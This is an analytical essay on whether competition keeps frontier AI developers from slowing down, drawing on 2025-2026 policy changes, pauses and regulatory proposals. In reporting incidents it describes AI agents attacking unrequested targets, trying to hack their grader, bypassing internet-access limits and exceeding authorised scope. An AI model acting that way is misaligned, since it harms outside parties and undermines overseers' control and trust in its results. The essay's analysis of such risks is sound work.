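Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic slowed down, its competitors would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire the researchers who want to work at the frontier. He expects that progress would slow only slightly even if everyone who shares his worries left the industry.

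Karnofsky has a conflict of interest. His wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president, which gives him a large financial stake, and his argument defends working there. But the argument can be tested by whether developers would sign an agreement to slow down that they all trusted. Such an agreement could solve much of the problem if most developers privately want to slow down, but if many don't, they will refuse to sign and only a law will stop them.

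Karnofsky's objection weakens Christiano's argument less than it may seem to. A developer who doesn't believe in the danger puts the same pressure on a worried rival as one who believes in it and cheats. Karnofsky denies that the racers regret racing, but he agrees that the race is dangerous. He says the risk can't become really low without government policy, because everyone would have to leave the race and follow the same rules.

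### Policies that depend on rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for deciding which safeguards a dangerous model needs. When OpenAI updated the policy in April 2025, it said it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

OpenAI attached several conditions. It would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause still drew criticism.

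The conditions are weaker than they look. If two companies' safeguards both rate 8 out of 10 and one company drops to 3, the other could drop to 4 and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once a rival has released a dangerous system. Anyone who wants help with a cyberattack can already get it from the rival's system, so a second poorly guarded system may add little risk. Christiano expected developers to make this excuse, that a less careful competitor would do the same thing anyway. The excuse is more reasonable for misuse than for misalignment, because a second system that nobody can control adds a danger of its own.

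The clause permits OpenAI to weaken its safeguards, but it doesn't show that the company has done so. Also, when OpenAI updated the policy, weaker safeguards would probably have done limited harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* says the company had until then been confident that its models were safe because they were too limited to pose severe risks in areas such as biology, even without safeguards. OpenAI expected stronger models to need more planning and coordination.

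Anthropic's policy changed in a similar direction. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities, used to contain an unconditional pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic removed the pledge in February 2026, and Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This is close to what the argument predicts. A company that would have paused for safety reasons now decides whether to pause based on how far behind its rivals are. Anthropic could reply that the old pledge was a mistake because a pause by a company without a lead only lets someone else go first, but competition would still be its reason for not pausing.

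By June, Anthropic had made a new pledge to slow down, but only if every rival did the same. *Same Song, New Ticker*, an article in Tech Trenches, a newsletter sceptical of the industry, calls it "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. If Karnofsky is right about his competitors, Anthropic will probably never have to keep it. But a company that wanted everyone to slow down, and feared doing it alone, would make the same pledge.

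### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is harder to explain by competition. In July, AI agents that the company was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and tried to hack the program that graded their work.

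OpenAI responded by moving engineers to security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said the company had paused a quarter of its production engineering projects, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In September it also paused training and some other uses of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India attributed that pause to an agent that had bypassed limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

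In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Brockman and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, write that the September pause put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage. If developers always put keeping up with their rivals first, OpenAI would have kept training the model and released it.

But the argument can hold even if developers act on some dangers. A model that goes outside its permitted scope can harm OpenAI's customers and expose the company to lawsuits, so OpenAI would have had good reasons to hold it back even if its managers cared about no one else. Competition should do the most damage when a system is profitable and its failures are slow, hidden or borne mainly by outsiders. Restraint is relatively easy when a model has attacked another company and the press has reported it.

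Christiano worried about the subtler failures that remain after developers fix the visible ones. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Whether the pause was an exception to his argument depends on whether those safeguards deal with the agents' motives or just block the route that one of them took.

Altman wrote in a September post, covered by Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. He accepted that such measures would slow the company down, and didn't think developers had to wait for a law or an exemption from competition rules before acting.

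### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities from a huge amount of data. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident had led to the delay, that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and that it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

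Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a six-to-twelve-month lead over a Chinese one. METR also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in about twelve weeks the year before.

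The true cost is probably lower, because the company didn't stop all its research. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller projects continued and would make up for some of the delay. But Anthropic also moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to work such as safety and monitoring, and it was moving more than 100 other employees. It had also put the general release of new frontier models on hold until it got better at detecting misuse.

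Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when pretraining begins. Meanwhile, the company kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out in September, ten days after Amodei's first essay on slowing down, and two more models followed on 9 November, ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading.

The newsletter also found the delay in the prospectus that Anthropic had filed on 26 October, before it sold shares to the public. The prospectus listed a delay of "more than a month" among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. Tech Trenches finds this suspicious because Anthropic later presented the already disclosed delay as leadership. But a false statement in a prospectus could have legal consequences, as the newsletter admits,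 so Anthropic probably did delay something.

The warning is also good evidence that Anthropic believes the argument's claim about competition. A company telling people about to buy its shares that caution may cost it money is more convincing than a chief executive complaining about competitive pressure in an essay, who may just be making excuses. Still, a prospectus lists many things that might go wrong, and this one doesn't show how large Anthropic expected the loss to be.

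Investors seem not to have minded the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes the same day, which forced some funds to buy. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay, but it also doesn't support the idea that shareholders punish every act of restraint.

Anthropic had also delayed a model before. Amodei wrote in October that the company had withheld its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." The delay began in the same month that Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause, so the company acted more carefully than its policy required. Its lead may partly explain this, since a company several months ahead can wait without falling behind, as teams with large leads can in *Racing to the Precipice*.

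None of this contradicts the prediction that developers hold back less than they would like. Amodei wrote in September that spending an extra year or two improving alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Six weeks is 6% to 12% of that time. He might want to spread the rest over several later delays, but he also argued that coordination would let developers take the time they need without giving up their commercial advantage, which implies that he expects them to lose some of it if they slow down alone.

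### Calls for limits on everyone

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about AI that automates AI research. It warns that capabilities might advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems, and that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" this acceleration. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing AI development across the whole frontier.

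The signatories wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which would have been much harder to support. Still, their names are strong evidence that regret about the race extends beyond a few outsiders. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Such knowledge matters because a developer that wants to slow down may not know how many of its rivals want the same thing.

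Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, gave nearly the same account as Christiano had. He wrote that going slower would help, but that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally." The companies' later pauses show that this was a little too strong, although none of them stopped developing AI altogether.

Amodei's September essay argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown what a misaligned group of agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company with the same access as an employee. He also proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian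 countries.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that developers should slow the pace and said that OpenAI would adopt evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right" but proposed no policy. Evaluators don't slow a company down much by themselves, but they would let rivals check whether it was keeping a promise to slow down. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals can keep such promises only if they detect each other's cheating quickly.

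Governments were less willing to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and keep the United States dominant. Amodei's position gave that accusation some support, since he wants to keep American export controls in place during negotiations. Both reactions fit Karnofsky's description of actors who want to win more than they want an agreement.

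On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press described it as voluntary, with provisions for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Amodei welcomed it as support for steps like the evaluators he had proposed. But the accord is a weak remedy for the problem the employees had described, because an auditor can only check the promises a company has made, and a company that breaks a voluntary accord faces no legal penalty.

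In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls for a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. It would also limit how fast companies could use AI to build better AI, and stop them from training or deploying models beyond certain levels of capability unless safety had also improved. He still considers a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

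The speed limit allows an unusually direct comparison between what a developer does alone and what it would do if its rivals had to do the same. Anthropic doesn't let a new model that advances the frontier do research on more capable models for its first 14 days, though the model may work on safety. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long.

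Suppose a company finishes such a model every 48 days, the gap between Anthropic's releases of 22 September and 9 November. With a 14-day wait, it can use each model for 34 days of research before the next one is ready. With a 60-day wait, it can't use a model for research until 12 days after it has finished the next one. The longer wait would be a serious burden, and Anthropic has not taken it on alone. Amodei calls the shorter wait an experiment, so caution about an untested rule may explain part of the difference between the two, but the argument does predict such a difference.

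Altman and Brockman published their statement a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people, and they want developers to share safety standards so that careful developers don't lose out to less careful ones. They are less hostile to competition than a reader of Amodei's two essays might expect a worried developer to be. They say it gives people choice and prevents a concentration of power, and they want several developers to survive, as OpenAI's founders did.

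### Would the rules help the companies that want them?

David Sacks, an investor who advised the Trump administration on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit instead of the public's. In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had continued to argue for regulation despite accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

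Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder, made a more detailed version of the charge after the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, he argued that frontier companies can afford large legal teams and would end up writing the rules and shutting everyone else out. He also complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off.

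The charge is plausible for testing and paperwork. A large company can spread the expense over billions of dollars of revenue, while a new competitor must pay before it has sold anything. Rules that block training above a certain capability level could also protect companies that have already passed it.

It is less plausible that Amodei chose the speed limit only to protect his company's position. A small company that doesn't train frontier models would not have to wait, and the developers that get the most research out of their own models would lose the most. Anthropic says that Claude writes more than 80% of the code it adds to its systems, so a 60-day wait would slow Anthropic down a lot. The limit might also help weaker developers catch up.

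Le Pogam's complaint about officials is a good one whatever Amodei's motives are. A regulator that can stop any AI project has some of the power that people fear in a dominant developer. It could favour one company or serve a government that wanted AI for itself. Anyone who thinks competition makes a regulator necessary still has to explain who would prevent the regulator from abusing that power.

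### Which explanation fits best?

Not every failure to slow down is evidence for the argument. Amodei writes that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, and he compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he believed this, Anthropic would have carried on in 2023 even without rivals. Christiano took the opposite view in 2016, arguing that researchers could make progress on alignment long before powerful systems existed.

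Incidents explain the timing of OpenAI's pauses better than competition does. OpenAI had strong rivals both before and after July 2026, but its largest pauses came after its agents had misbehaved. Incidents don't explain everything, because Anthropic began withholding Mythos in February. Explaining pauses by incidents is also more compatible with Christiano's explanation than it seems, because an attack can convince managers that the danger is greater than they thought while rivals still limit how long they are willing to stop.

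Commercial interest is harder to separate from the rest. Alberto reports that some readers took Amodei's September essay for a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale. But a reputation for safety could be worth money even to a company that was sincere about it. Amodei says Anthropic deliberately makes use of such a reputation. When people join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it can counteract the race to the bottom, which he considers very real.

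Amodei's evidence is his own experience of hiring, but OpenAI's quick promise to adopt evaluators is consistent with his account. The effect is probably strongest for measures that applicants and customers can see and that don't delay the next model. Karnofsky expected a company that slowed down to lose recruits to its rivals. Both could be right if talented people like working for a responsible company but also want to work on the best models. In that case, competition would improve the less burdensome kinds of safety but discourage long delays.

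Sincere disagreement about the danger probably best explains Trump's refusal, and perhaps some developers' conduct. Google's motives are less clear. Freedom Bunker points out that it released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and that one of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had spoken in September of early signs that AI was improving itself. The people who approved those releases may not have been worried, or may have been worried but unwilling to let Anthropic and OpenAI get further ahead. Senior Google employees signed the July statement, so at least some people there feel the pressure that Christiano described.

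The developers that held back most visibly were among the leaders. Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI had pulled so far ahead that others would struggle to catch them. A six-week delay is easier to accept in that position, and it doesn't show what either company would do if it were behind. Anthropic may have to decide in January whether to wait longer. If it is still unhappy with its safety work by then, and a competitor has just released a much better model, a further delay would be stronger evidence against the argument than anything the companies did in 2026.
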